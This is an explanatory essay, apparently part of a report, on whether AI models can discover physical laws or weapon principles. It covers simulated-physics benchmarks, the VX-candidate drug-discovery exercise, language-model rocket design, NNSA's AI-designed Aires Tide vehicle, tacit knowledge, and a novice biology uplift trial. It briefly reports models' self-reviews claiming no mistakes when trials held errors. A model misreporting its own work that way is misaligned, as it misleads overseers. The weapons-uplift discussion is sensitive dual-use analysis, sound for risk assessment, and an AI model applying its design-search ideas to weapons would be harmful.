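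The puzzle itself may have caused some of the errors. If the swing shrinks by 1% a second, its square shrinks by about 2%, so the rule can't hold for every quantity at once, and solving the puzzle requires choosing which quantities count as directly measurable. This ambiguity explains the failed self-reviews less well. In each of the three worlds, at least two thirds of the trials that contained a mistake ended with a self-review reporting none.

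Unlike Zhang's models, those in *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) could run experiments. They did so in 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws of motion, where, for example, forces reverse over time or hidden particles pull on visible ones. The model chooses where to place test particles and how fast they start, and the simulator returns their paths with added noise. After several rounds, the model submits a written explanation and a program that predicts new paths. It passes if the predictions are accurate and another language model, using an expert's marking guide, judges the explanation correct.

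Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%, respectively. Slightly older models scored much lower. GPT-5.4, for example, passed about 1% on a single attempt. Newer models have come out since, so the best current scores may be higher.

The gap between one attempt and five is informative. If every world were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with a 26.4% chance each time would pass within five attempts in

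1 − (1 − 0.264)⁵ ≈ 78%

of worlds. Opus managed 50%, so its successes were concentrated in certain worlds, and repeating the attempt did little for the rest. The hardest worlds were those with something important out of sight, such as extra dimensions or an unseen kind of particle. Wiemann and colleagues put most of these failures down to too little experimentation. In one case, a model missed a force that varied over time because it hadn't taken measurements at enough different times.

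Wiemann and colleagues also found that a model can predict accurately without finding the correct explanation. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Opus gave slightly better explanations and gained more from extra rounds of experiments. They suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the law's numbers without reconsidering the basic idea. Zhang recounts that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar point when OpenAI described its video generator Sora as an implicit simulator of physics. LeCun argued that generating plausible pixels is not the same as having a causal model of the world.

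*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example of how a test of prediction can go wrong. Physicists often look for a simplified description of a complicated system and require that the simplified quantities predict their own future. The study tried the emptiest possible description, which replaces every state of the system with zero:

Q(x) = 0

A description that represents every state of a system as zero predicts its own future perfectly but contains no information about the system. It passed the prediction test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. It failed every time on a second test, which checked whether it preserved quantities that the researchers had chosen in advance. An automated search for new principles would need checks of the second kind, chosen by someone who knows enough to do so.

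In both sets of experiments, the models knew from the task that there was a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, removed this hint. They put models in simulated worlds where, for example, heavier objects fall more slowly, and let them build tools and follow their own questions. This setup is closer to the position of a scientist who discovers something unexpected. The models did not investigate some anomalies and only partly identified the altered laws. The results are consistent with a study by Ríos-García and colleagues, cited by Wiemann and colleagues, in which AI agents ignored evidence in 68% of their reasoning records and changed their minds because of a refutation in only 26%.

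These experiments strongly suggest that current models can do more than retrieve and assemble existing knowledge. The best models found many of the laws governing the simulated worlds, even though nobody had published those laws. However, the worlds are small, and people designed each one to have a law that a capable solver could find.

### A conjecture from 1946

Mathematics has produced a stronger case, involving a real question whose answer nobody knew. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form a triangle with three such pairs, and four points can have at most five. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum grows only slightly faster than n.

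Zhang reports that in May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to this conjecture, constructed by an internal reasoning model. OpenAI verified it jointly with nine outside mathematicians. Contamination is unlikely, since mathematicians had been looking for an answer for 80 years and the training text could hardly have contained one that none of them knew. The ingredients may well have been in print, so how much of this counts as derivation, rather than extremely clever assembly, depends partly on how those terms are defined. One success also doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

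Zhang classes this as the highest of three levels of autonomy that AI systems have reached in science, but points out that people supplied the problem and the criterion for success, and checked the result. His middle level includes systems such as Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which drew on the literature to propose new uses for existing drugs. Those proposals need a laboratory to confirm them, whereas anyone with enough skill can check a mathematical construction on paper.

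That difference limits what the Erdős result implies for weapons. The result suggests that a model may be able to work out a consequence of known theory that every human expert has missed. Some weapon principles could be such consequences, if the relevant physics is already well measured and published. Others depend on a fact about nature that someone must first observe.

### What reasoning can't replace

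Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes this limit precise. For two theories A and B and some data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D | A) / P(D | B)

The left side is the odds of A against B after seeing the data, and the first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the data if A is true divided by their probability if B is true. If both theories predict the data equally well, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many times a model processes the same data.

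The discovery of nuclear fission shows how this works. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and found new radioactive substances. Most physicists took these to be elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus had instead broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up, because the theory of the time gave little reason to expect such a split.

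Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist in 1934 put the odds of a broken nucleus against a heavier element at 1 to 1,000. New radioactive substances were about equally likely on both theories, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the odds remained 1 to 1,000. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a product they had taken for radium behaved chemically like barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Say that this result had a probability of 0.9 if the nucleus had broken, and 0.00001 if it had not, to allow for a contaminated sample or a mistake. The likelihood ratio is then 90,000, and the odds become

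1/1,000 × 90,000 = 90 to 1

in favour of a broken nucleus. The idea had been in print for four years. What had been missing was a measurement that could tell the two theories apart.

A reasonable objection to this example is that a better reasoner might have raised the estimated odds of fission from 1 in 1,000 to a level that justified an experiment. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the barium within weeks, using a picture of the nucleus that physicists already had, and a better reasoner might have done the same calculation earlier. People and models don't see all the consequences of a theory at once, so further reasoning can change their estimates. Physicists could therefore have worked out which experiment to do, but they would still have had to do it to find out whether fission happened and how readily.

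In 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction driven by neutrons, but he did not know of an element that could sustain one. He had derived an important part of a weapon principle but could do little with it until other people had made the measurements. A vintage model such as Talkie would have even less to work from, because its training text ends more than a year before James Chadwick identified the neutron in 1932.

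For weapons that already exist, the decisive experiments are often public, and so is the fact that the weapon works. That fact is very informative, because by Bayes' rule it rules out every theory on which the weapon could not work. The Livermore physicists had this advantage. To find an entirely new principle, a model would need an experiment, or a simulator whose equations already covered the case.

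### Einstein's library in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As Zhang describes it, the tester would give an AI system all the knowledge available before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

By the standard of Bayes' rule, this is a fairer challenge than fission would be, because much of the evidence was already in print. Zhang lists what Einstein started from: the constant speed of light, Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and an oddity in the orbit of Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

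Astronomers had other explanations, such as unseen matter near the Sun, but they could adjust the amount of matter to fit almost any shift, so a good fit was weaker evidence. If unseen matter was equally likely to produce any shift from 0 to 100 arcseconds, the chance of a value within one arcsecond of 43 was only about 2%. General relativity gives 43 with nothing to adjust. The likelihood ratio would be about 50 to 1 in its favour, but only someone who had already thought of the theory could make this comparison.

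The exact cutoff matters because Einstein published a paper in 1911 on how gravity bends light. The paper contained some of the reasoning that led to general relativity, but predicted only half as much bending as the final theory. The Decoder describes the same proposal as a model trained *through* 1911, and a model trained on that paper would have a considerable head start.

The choice of question matters too. A tester who asks for a new theory of gravity has already chosen the problem, but Einstein's contemporaries did not agree that gravity was the one to work on. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that a breakthrough of this kind would require AI systems that can identify the right questions, sustain a risky hypothesis long enough to test it, and construct new theoretical frameworks, perhaps with new mathematics. The experiments with free exploration suggest that current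 systems are weak at identifying the question.

Nobody can run the test properly yet. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to get harder to control as vintage models grow, and a model large enough to have a chance of passing would need far more old text than the 54 billion tokens they collected. Even a failure would not be very reassuring about weapons, because most weapons apply physics and chemistry that scientists already understood at the time. Working out such applications is closer to the Erdős problem, or to the simpler worlds in *DiscoverPhysics*, than to replacing Newton's theory of gravity.

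## Searching for designs with simulators and predictive models

If a computer can calculate how well a proposed design would perform, it can also try thousands of designs and keep the good ones, so a designer doesn't always have to reason from known physics to the finished object. Engineers did this long before chatbots existed. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that looked like bent paper clips but worked. A program had designed them by varying the bends in a wire, simulating each version and building new versions from the best.

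### How the loop works

Suppose an engineer uses design search to find a footbridge that carries a given load with as little steel as possible. The simulator filters out the bridges that would break and ranks the rest by weight. The program then varies the lightest ones for the next round. After a few hundred rounds, the bridge may be very light.

The winning design might include an odd diagonal beam, kept because every version without it was heavier. An engineer who studied the beam might work out what it does and learn a principle to use elsewhere, but the program can find the design without one. The loop is also limited to the kinds of design its programmer allowed for, so a program that can only move straight beams around will never produce a suspension bridge.

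Generative AI mainly improves the designs proposed for simulation. Testing random changes wastes most of the simulation time, whereas a model trained on existing molecules or machines can start with candidates that are at least plausible. A language model can also propose the next change based on the simulator's output.

The scores come from either a simulator or a predictive model, which estimates performance from past measurements. Predictive models are useful when nobody can solve the physical equations, as with a molecule's effect on a living body. *AI in drug design*, a review of the field, traces such models in chemistry back to simple statistical formulas from the 19th century. It notes that they have helped to design marketed drugs and that regulators accept them for assessing the risks of chemicals.

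### What a bad score costs

A score is only an estimate of how good a design really is, and its errors limit what the loop can achieve. Let Q be the true quality of a candidate and S its score, both measured in standard deviations above or below the average candidate. Let r be the correlation between them, which is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a useless one. If both follow a bell curve, then

Q = rS + e

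where e is the part of the quality that the score misses. It averages zero, whatever the score. If the program picks the candidate with the highest score out of n, the expected true gain is therefore

r × M(n)

where M(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For 1,000 candidates, M is about 3.24. With r = 0.9 the chosen design is on average 0.9 × 3.24 ≈ 2.92 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. With r = 0.3 it is only 0.97 better.

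| Candidates | M(n) | True gain, r = 0.9 | True gain, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 1.46 |

With the poor score, going from 1,000 candidates to a million takes a thousand times more computing and adds about half a standard deviation. Replacing the poor score with the good one adds almost two, still with 1,000 candidates. A perfect score would do slightly better with four candidates than the poor score does with 1,000.

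The poor score also overstates how good its top-ranked design is. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has a score of about 3.24, so a designer who takes the score at face value will expect a design more than three times as far above average as the one they get.

This arithmetic probably overstates how useful a poor score is, because it assumes that the correlation is the same everywhere. A search moves towards extreme candidates, which are often unlike the ones used to check the score. For example, the flat-plate formula for lift is accurate at small angles but gives its top score to a plate standing upright in the wind, which produces almost no lift. Repeating the loop doesn't fix an error like this, because every round uses the same faulty score. The usual remedy is to build some of the candidates, measure them and correct the score, which takes time and materials.

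### Drug-discovery software and nerve agents

The best-known warning about design search in weapons came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina firm that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company's software normally used toxicity data to avoid dangerous side effects. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to see what it would produce if they used it to look for toxic molecules similar to the nerve agent VX.

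They left a 2015 Mac running overnight. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including VX, other known chemical weapons and many apparently new molecules. The company's scoring method predicted that many of the new ones would be more toxic than VX. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, so they stopped without narrowing the list further by computer or testing anything on it.

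The software probably did not retrieve VX from its training data. The researchers had not entered VX's exact structure, and in their 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* they reported that the training data did not include the nerve agents that the software produced. The software still had plenty of relevant chemistry to work from. Its training data covered other toxic compounds, and the company had previously used it to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body as VX. Doctors use some medicines of this kind to treat Alzheimer's disease.

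People supplied the weapon principle. Urbina and Ekins started from a known nerve agent, and decades of published pharmacology had already explained what such agents do. The software searched for molecules that fitted that principle. Finding an unknown way of poisoning people without being given a target would have been much closer to deriving a principle.

No one in the study physically checked the listed molecules, but some were known agents that governments had made and tested in the 20th century. Their presence shows that the search could reach molecules that work as weapons. It is much weaker evidence about the new candidates, because a predictive model can be right about well-known agents and still produce mostly false positives.

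Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of 40,000 candidate sweeteners are really sweeter than sugar. If a predictive model flags 90% of those 40 and 5% of the others, it flags 36 real sweeteners and 1,998 duds, so fewer than 2% of the molecules it flags are sweeter than sugar. Nobody can do this calculation for the 40,000 toxic candidates from the published results, and for good reason nobody has made those molecules to test them.

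King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), which announces the commentary co-written by a member of the university's staff, describes the exercise as a thought experiment that became "a computational proof". The exercise showed that producing the list was easy. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought regulating the software would be premature without better evidence that it helps anyone develop a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought the ease of generating so many candidates could still speed up the process. These views are compatible, because a long list saves time for someone who can make and test the candidates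 but may be nearly useless to anyone else.

Developers of some newer generators discuss this risk. *HybridMolGen*, a paper on a system for designing drug-like molecules, acknowledges that the same method could produce toxic compounds. Its developers made toxicity filtering mandatory and promised safety constraints in the released models. The filter relies on predicted toxicity, so prediction errors limit it just as they limit a search.

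### Model rockets

The nerve-agent exercise used a specialised chemical generator. *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) tested whether language models could run the loop on an ordinary engineering problem. It connected several of them to RocketPy, which simulates the flight of the large model rockets that university teams enter in competitions.

In the first of two tasks, the rocket had to get as close as possible to a height of 3,048 metres (10,000 feet). Half of the 100 points depended on the height, and the rest on cost, drift, a gentle landing and whether the rocket stayed in one piece. The second task was to land near a chosen point about 5.7 kilometres away, and accuracy counted for 75% of the score. Each model received the weather, a list of commercial parts, an example design and the code that calculated the score. Simonds either took ten independent designs and kept the best, or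 gave the model its earlier designs and results and asked for a better one.

| Designer | Height: average design | Height: best of ten | Height: best with feedback | Landing: average design | Landing: best of ten | Landing: best with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 62.1 | 69.7 | 75.7 | 28.5 | 56.6 | about 69 |
| o1 | 60.6 | 68.3 | about 69 | 31.2 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 57.4 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 29.3 | 50.7 | about 45 |
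| Human | – | – | 76.6 | – | – | 91.6 |

The same simulator selected the best designs and calculated their final scores, so r was 1 and repeated sampling gave its full benefit. The best of ten designs should score about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. Sampling gained o1 28.9 points on the landing task, which suggests a standard deviation of about 19 points among its designs. Claude gained 7.6 points on the height task, which suggests a standard deviation of about 5. Sampling helps most when a model's attempts vary a lot and there is a reliable way to identify the good ones.

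Simonds argues that the models learned from feedback because they scored higher with it than in the best of ten independent attempts. Claude probably did learn on the height task, where its scores climbed fairly steadily. But Simonds reports the best of three feedback runs, so ten rounds of feedback could involve thirty designs rather than ten. On the landing task, DeepSeek did better with ten independent attempts than with feedback.

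The human scored 44.3 on the first attempt at the height task, worse than most of the models, but had overtaken them by the fifth. On the landing task, the human's score rose from 46 to over 90 by the fifth attempt. There was only one human participant, who had several years' experience of university rocketry competitions, although the paper's abstract refers to "human experts". This person had ten attempts, and Simonds acknowledges that more attempts or a team might have produced better designs.

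#### Training a small model on the simulator

Simonds then trained a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on the simulator's scores. The training method produces a group of designs, scores them all, and compares each with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four designs score 40, 50, 60 and 90, their average is 60 and their standard deviation is about 18.7. The design that scored 90 has an advantage of about +1.6, and the one that scored 40 has an advantage of about −1.1. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make designs like the one that scored 90 more probable and designs like the one that scored 40 less probable. An ordinary search keeps the best designs, but this method also changes the model that will propose the next ones.

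The small model's average score rose from 19 to about 76 on the height task and from 2 to about 94 on the landing task. Its best designs scored 80.0 and 95.6, ahead of the human and all the larger models. On the landing task, even its average design was slightly better than the human's best, so one lucky design can't explain the result. Simonds estimates that the model needed about 3,000 simulated flights to pass the human, who had ten. The comparison is fair if flights can be simulated with little computing, but not if each one requires building a rocket.

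The prompt also included an instruction for the model to explain its choices "like a rocket scientist". The explanation did not affect the score, so a good design received the same reward in training whether its explanation was right or wrong.

The best landing design came down 12 metres from its target in the simulation, an error of about 0.2% of the distance. Simonds cites tests in which RocketPy predicted the peak height of real rockets to within 2%, or about 60 metres for a rocket that reaches 3,048 metres. The search was therefore making adjustments much finer than the simulator's errors in those tests, and small changes to a design sometimes had disproportionately large effects on its flight. A real rocket built to the same design would probably not land within 12 metres of the target, especially if the wind changed, but no one built one to test this.

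The models had probably not memorised the answers, because the combination of parts, weather and scoring rules was rather specific. But they chose motors from a catalogue and adjusted dimensions within a template that Simonds had written, so they did not have to discover how rockets work. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a small model can tune a familiar kind of machine better than a competent person if it has a fast simulator and a clear score. The language models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well use feedback better.

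Simonds worries that such systems could lower the barriers to dangerous technologies, including those that governments have protected through secrecy and the need for expertise. His experiment makes this plausible where a good simulator is freely available, as RocketPy is for model rockets. Without RocketPy, the small model would have had nothing to learn from.

### Aires Tide

In the United States, the owners of some of the best weapons simulators have connected a language model to them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, announced a vehicle called Aires Tide in June 2026. It is a cone about 3.4 metres (11 feet) long that carries instruments instead of a weapon, to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target.

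Brandon Williams, who runs the agency, describes the design process in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), an article for War on the Rocks. He writes that engineers gave specifications for the vehicle and its payload to a commercial frontier model, which produced thousands of initial options. After simulations narrowed these down, the engineers and the model refined the remaining designs over several rounds. People made the final choice and checked it against the original requirements.

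The model ran on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that is not connected to outside networks. Staff from the company that supplied the model spent most of a year getting it to work there. The simulations ran on El Capitan at Livermore, one of the fastest computers in the world. *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, SIGNAL Media's interview with the project's leaders at Sandia National Laboratories, lists "OpenAI Version 3" among the tools. This may mean o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. If so, the project did not need a model that would count as advanced today.

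Daniel Turner, who led the work at Sandia, gives an example of what the model did. An engineer might want a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without overheating as the vehicle passes through the atmosphere. The model would run the simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Turner says engineers had previously spent nearly all their time setting up such calculations by hand.

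#### Who designed it

Williams writes that the vehicle's "principal designer was another machine". The laboratories' own descriptions are more modest. Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026) reports that the team used AI tools to design the internal shape and structure, including where to put sensors and power connections, and to improve how the vehicle handles heat and stress. Livermore (LLNL) is more cautious still. It lists its contribution as "AI-enabled payload optimization" and expertise in modelling and simulation, and calls the project a demonstration that explores new ways to design flight test vehicles.

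These accounts suggest that the model did much of the detailed design work on a problem that experienced people had defined. The laboratories had been building test vehicles for decades, so neither the purpose of the vehicle nor the physics of its flight was new. Engineers wrote the specifications, worked with the model during the refinement and selected the result, which makes it hard to argue that the model worked anything out on its own. There is no public record of the failed options, so outsiders can't tell how many of the thousands were any good or how much the engineers had to correct.

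#### The claimed savings

NNSA (2026) says that the approach made the vehicle 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than "traditional manufacturing". Sandia Lab News reports that the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, instead of the usual two years or so, which is closer to five times faster. Williams estimates that each flight test is "perhaps" ten times cheaper than with an ordinary test vehicle, which costs $1–2 million. These figures may measure slightly different things, and the people publishing them have an interest in the project's success.

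Even if the figures are accurate, they don't measure AI's contribution. The team printed the body from metal powder as seven nested pieces, all together, in less than six days. Printing also wastes much less metal than cutting parts from a solid block. Williams attributes some of the saving to the laboratories building the vehicle themselves. A fair test of the model would give two teams the same printer and simulators, and let only one use AI. The laboratories have not reported such a comparison.

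#### The flight tests

Aires Tide was physically tested, unlike the toxic molecules and the model rockets. In May 2026 the team ran two drop tests from about 32,000 feet (9,750 metres) over the Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah. NNSA calls both tests successful. According to SIGNAL Media, the vehicles were smaller versions of Aires Tide, a hydrogen balloon carried them up, and the team recovered one of them. Sandia Lab News describes the version dropped on 19 May as half-scale. Sandia had also tested models in its wind tunnels.

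The drops are good evidence that the design process produced something that could fly stably and send back data. They are weaker evidence about the conditions that a missile warhead meets. Without any air resistance, an object that falls from a height h reaches a speed of

v = √(2gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 9,750 metres this gives about 440 metres a second, and air resistance makes the real figure lower. The warhead of a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000 metres a second. It therefore has at least 250 times as much energy of motion per kilogram, much of which ends up as heat in the surrounding air and in the vehicle. A balloon drop can't show whether the simulations of heating were right at those speeds. Sandia describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator that it did not intend for production.

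### The Genesis Mission

NNSA presents Aires Tide as the first tangible result of the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. Under the programme, the Department of Energy is to link supercomputers at the US national laboratories with AI models, experimental facilities and government data. The design of Aires Tide began the month before the order, so the programme must have adopted a project already under way.

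Much of the Genesis Mission is unrelated to weapons. LLNL is leading ten of its early projects and contributing to 19 more, on subjects such as fusion energy, biology, materials, and the climate and other Earth systems. But Williams also names the nuclear stockpile as a priority. He expects the platform to use classified data to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production, and he wants the agency to be able to produce new kinds of weapons quickly. If these plans succeeded, the result would be vertical proliferation.

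The same loop is appearing in the laboratories' civilian research. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes a system in which reasoning models set up, run and analyse simulations for fusion research at Livermore. The system's results are simulated, so they depend on the physics codes, just as Simonds's rockets depend on RocketPy.

Anyone may be able to license a commercial AI model similar to those at the weapons laboratories, but Livermore and Los Alamos also have simulation codes that they have compared with decades of experiments, including nuclear tests. In the earlier arithmetic, they probably have a much higher r than an outsider for anything those experiments cover. This gives some support to Williams's claim that an ordinary user who asked an AI model to design a nuclear weapon would get nothing useful. His claim is less convincing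 for technologies whose simulators are public and well tested.

The advantage can also grow with each test. NNSA plans to use the data from the Aires Tide drops to improve later systems designed in the same way. Each flight lets the engineers compare a prediction with a measurement and correct the simulator, so the next search scores designs more accurately. A group that can only run simulations cannot make that correction.

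## From a design on paper to a working weapon

The Aires Tide engineers could print a vehicle, drop it from a balloon and compare its flight with the simulation. Someone with only a design from an AI model would still need materials, a workshop, people who knew how to use both, and somewhere to test the result.

### What a correct design leaves undone

Amateur telescope-making shows how much work can remain after the design is finished. The main mirror of a reflecting telescope has to curve like a parabola. If r is its radius and f is the distance at which it focuses light, the depth of the curve is

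d = r²/4f

A mirror 20 centimetres across that focuses light at 1.2 metres has a curve about 2.1 millimetres deep at its centre. A model could derive the formula for this depth or repeat it. But the finished surface must follow the curve to within roughly 70 nanometres, about a thousandth of the width of a human hair, and the formula doesn't help anyone achieve that precision.

A telescope maker needs suitable glass and polishing compounds, and equipment to hold and measure the mirror. Polishing takes skill, because small changes in pressure alter the mirror's shape. The errors are too small to see, so the maker has to test the surface with light, polish it and test it again. The parts must also work together, since even a nearly perfect mirror gives blurred images if its mount squeezes it. The telescope then has to reach a dark site with everything still aligned.

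Many amateurs manage all this. They can buy the glass legally, ask other makers for advice, and ruin a mirror without hurting anyone. A secret weapons builder has to do the same kinds of work, usually without those advantages.

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, divides weapons development into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation (turning the material into a usable weapon) and delivery. A builder has to get through every stage, and the worst obstacle depends on the weapon. For nuclear weapons it is usually the nuclear material, which takes an industry to produce. Biological agents are difficult to keep effective outside a laboratory because they are alive and behave unpredictably. Makers of chemical weapons need large quantities of controlled ingredients and must avoid poisoning themselves.

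Testing is difficult for a secret programme too, and simulation is only a partial substitute. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, cites research finding that between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests served to check the designers' computer codes, and that designers were often happy if a result came within 25% of the prediction. A new nuclear state has no past tests to check its simulations against. A full test isn't always necessary, though. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without having tested one like it, because it did not have enough uranium for another.

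### Could the world forget how to build the bomb?

The mirror polisher's skill is tacit knowledge, which Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh define as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Their 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that building nuclear weapons depends so heavily on such knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability to do it.

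The argument is that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, in a qualified sense, because the tacit knowledge needed to design them exists in people. If weapons designers trained no successors after disarmament, their practical skills would be lost when they died, though the physics would remain in textbooks. A later generation that wanted the bomb would have to learn those skills again by trial and error, much as the inventors did.

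Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence is mostly historical. Their newspaper article on the same research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, although Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos.

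Dennis adds that in the United States, Livermore's first designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two nuclear tests failed. He also reports that an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

These cases don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Livermore was deliberately trying designs and materials that Los Alamos had not used. Still, several well-funded programmes with good written information took years, which is hard to explain if that information was most of what they needed.

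The Nth Country Experiment is evidence against one version of the argument, that only people who have worked alongside experienced designers can produce a credible design. Its three physicists had no such training, although Livermore helped them. But they never had to make anything, and most of the problems in MacKenzie and Spinardi's history arose when people tried to turn a design into a device.

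The three also had some tacit knowledge from their doctoral research. Dennis makes a similar point about the original inventors, who could not have had any experience of building bombs but had plenty of experience in neighbouring fields. Many had learned electronics by building radios as a hobby. A model working for someone with no technical training would have to make up for that person's lack of both general technical experience and weapons experience.

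MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that their research did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device fairly quickly. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. This fits both the history and the experiment. It also means that a model that conveyed part of this knowledge could speed up a programme, even if it could not replace its engineers.

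How much practical knowledge a model could convey depends on whether that knowledge can be written down. Some of it is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to record it, but some skills may be impossible to describe. Weapons laboratories have put much of their understanding into computer codes, but the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that human judgement was still needed.

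### What weapons specialists expected from AI

Bajema and Zarka spent a year asking specialists how AI might affect each stage of development over the next five to ten years. They reviewed the literature, conducted interviews, ran a survey of about 150 questions and held a workshop. A US Department of Defense agency paid for the study. Respondents answered questions about the weapons they knew, and most came from the United States and allied countries.

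| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents per question | 20–42 | 29–53 | 17–34 |
| Where experts expected AI to help | Simulation and design, with small gains in manufacturing | Early research, routine laboratory work and larger-scale production | Predicting the properties of molecules, and controlling production |
| What they thought would remain difficult | Getting good data, practical skill, complex and closely guarded production | Unpredictable living systems, laboratory checks, practical skill | Skilled chemistry, suitable facilities and safe handling |

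For all three types, the respondents thought AI's greatest near-term effect would be on planning and disinformation, such as false reports that hamper the response to an attack. Bajema and Zarka summarise the survey by calling AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They conclude that its effect on the spread of these weapons is evolutionary rather than revolutionary, because it makes some work more efficient but leaves the main physical barriers in place. They warn that this could change within the five to ten years they studied.

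The survey shows what informed people expected in 2025, and they may be wrong. Bajema and Zarka deliberately favoured specialists who advise governments, partly because there are few historical cases of AI in weapons programmes to study. People with long experience of weapons programmes are well placed to describe the barriers but may be less able to judge how fast AI will improve.

The study also assumes that today's AI can directly help with a part of weapons development only if somebody has turned that part into relevant digital data, or if computers and machines can automate it. This assumption is sensible for a predictive model that learns from past measurements, but less secure for design search, because a simulator produces new data as the search runs. Simonds's small model designed rockets poorly at first and learned almost entirely from simulated flights. Missing data is probably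 harder to overcome at the weaponisation stage. As Bajema and Zarka note for biological agents, this work has little civilian use, so few people have published measurements that a model could learn from or a simulator could use.

Many of the experts interviewed also thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. A laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 tested a similar claim.

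### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests.

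For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, and the list of available supplies included items that the tasks did not require. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

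The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

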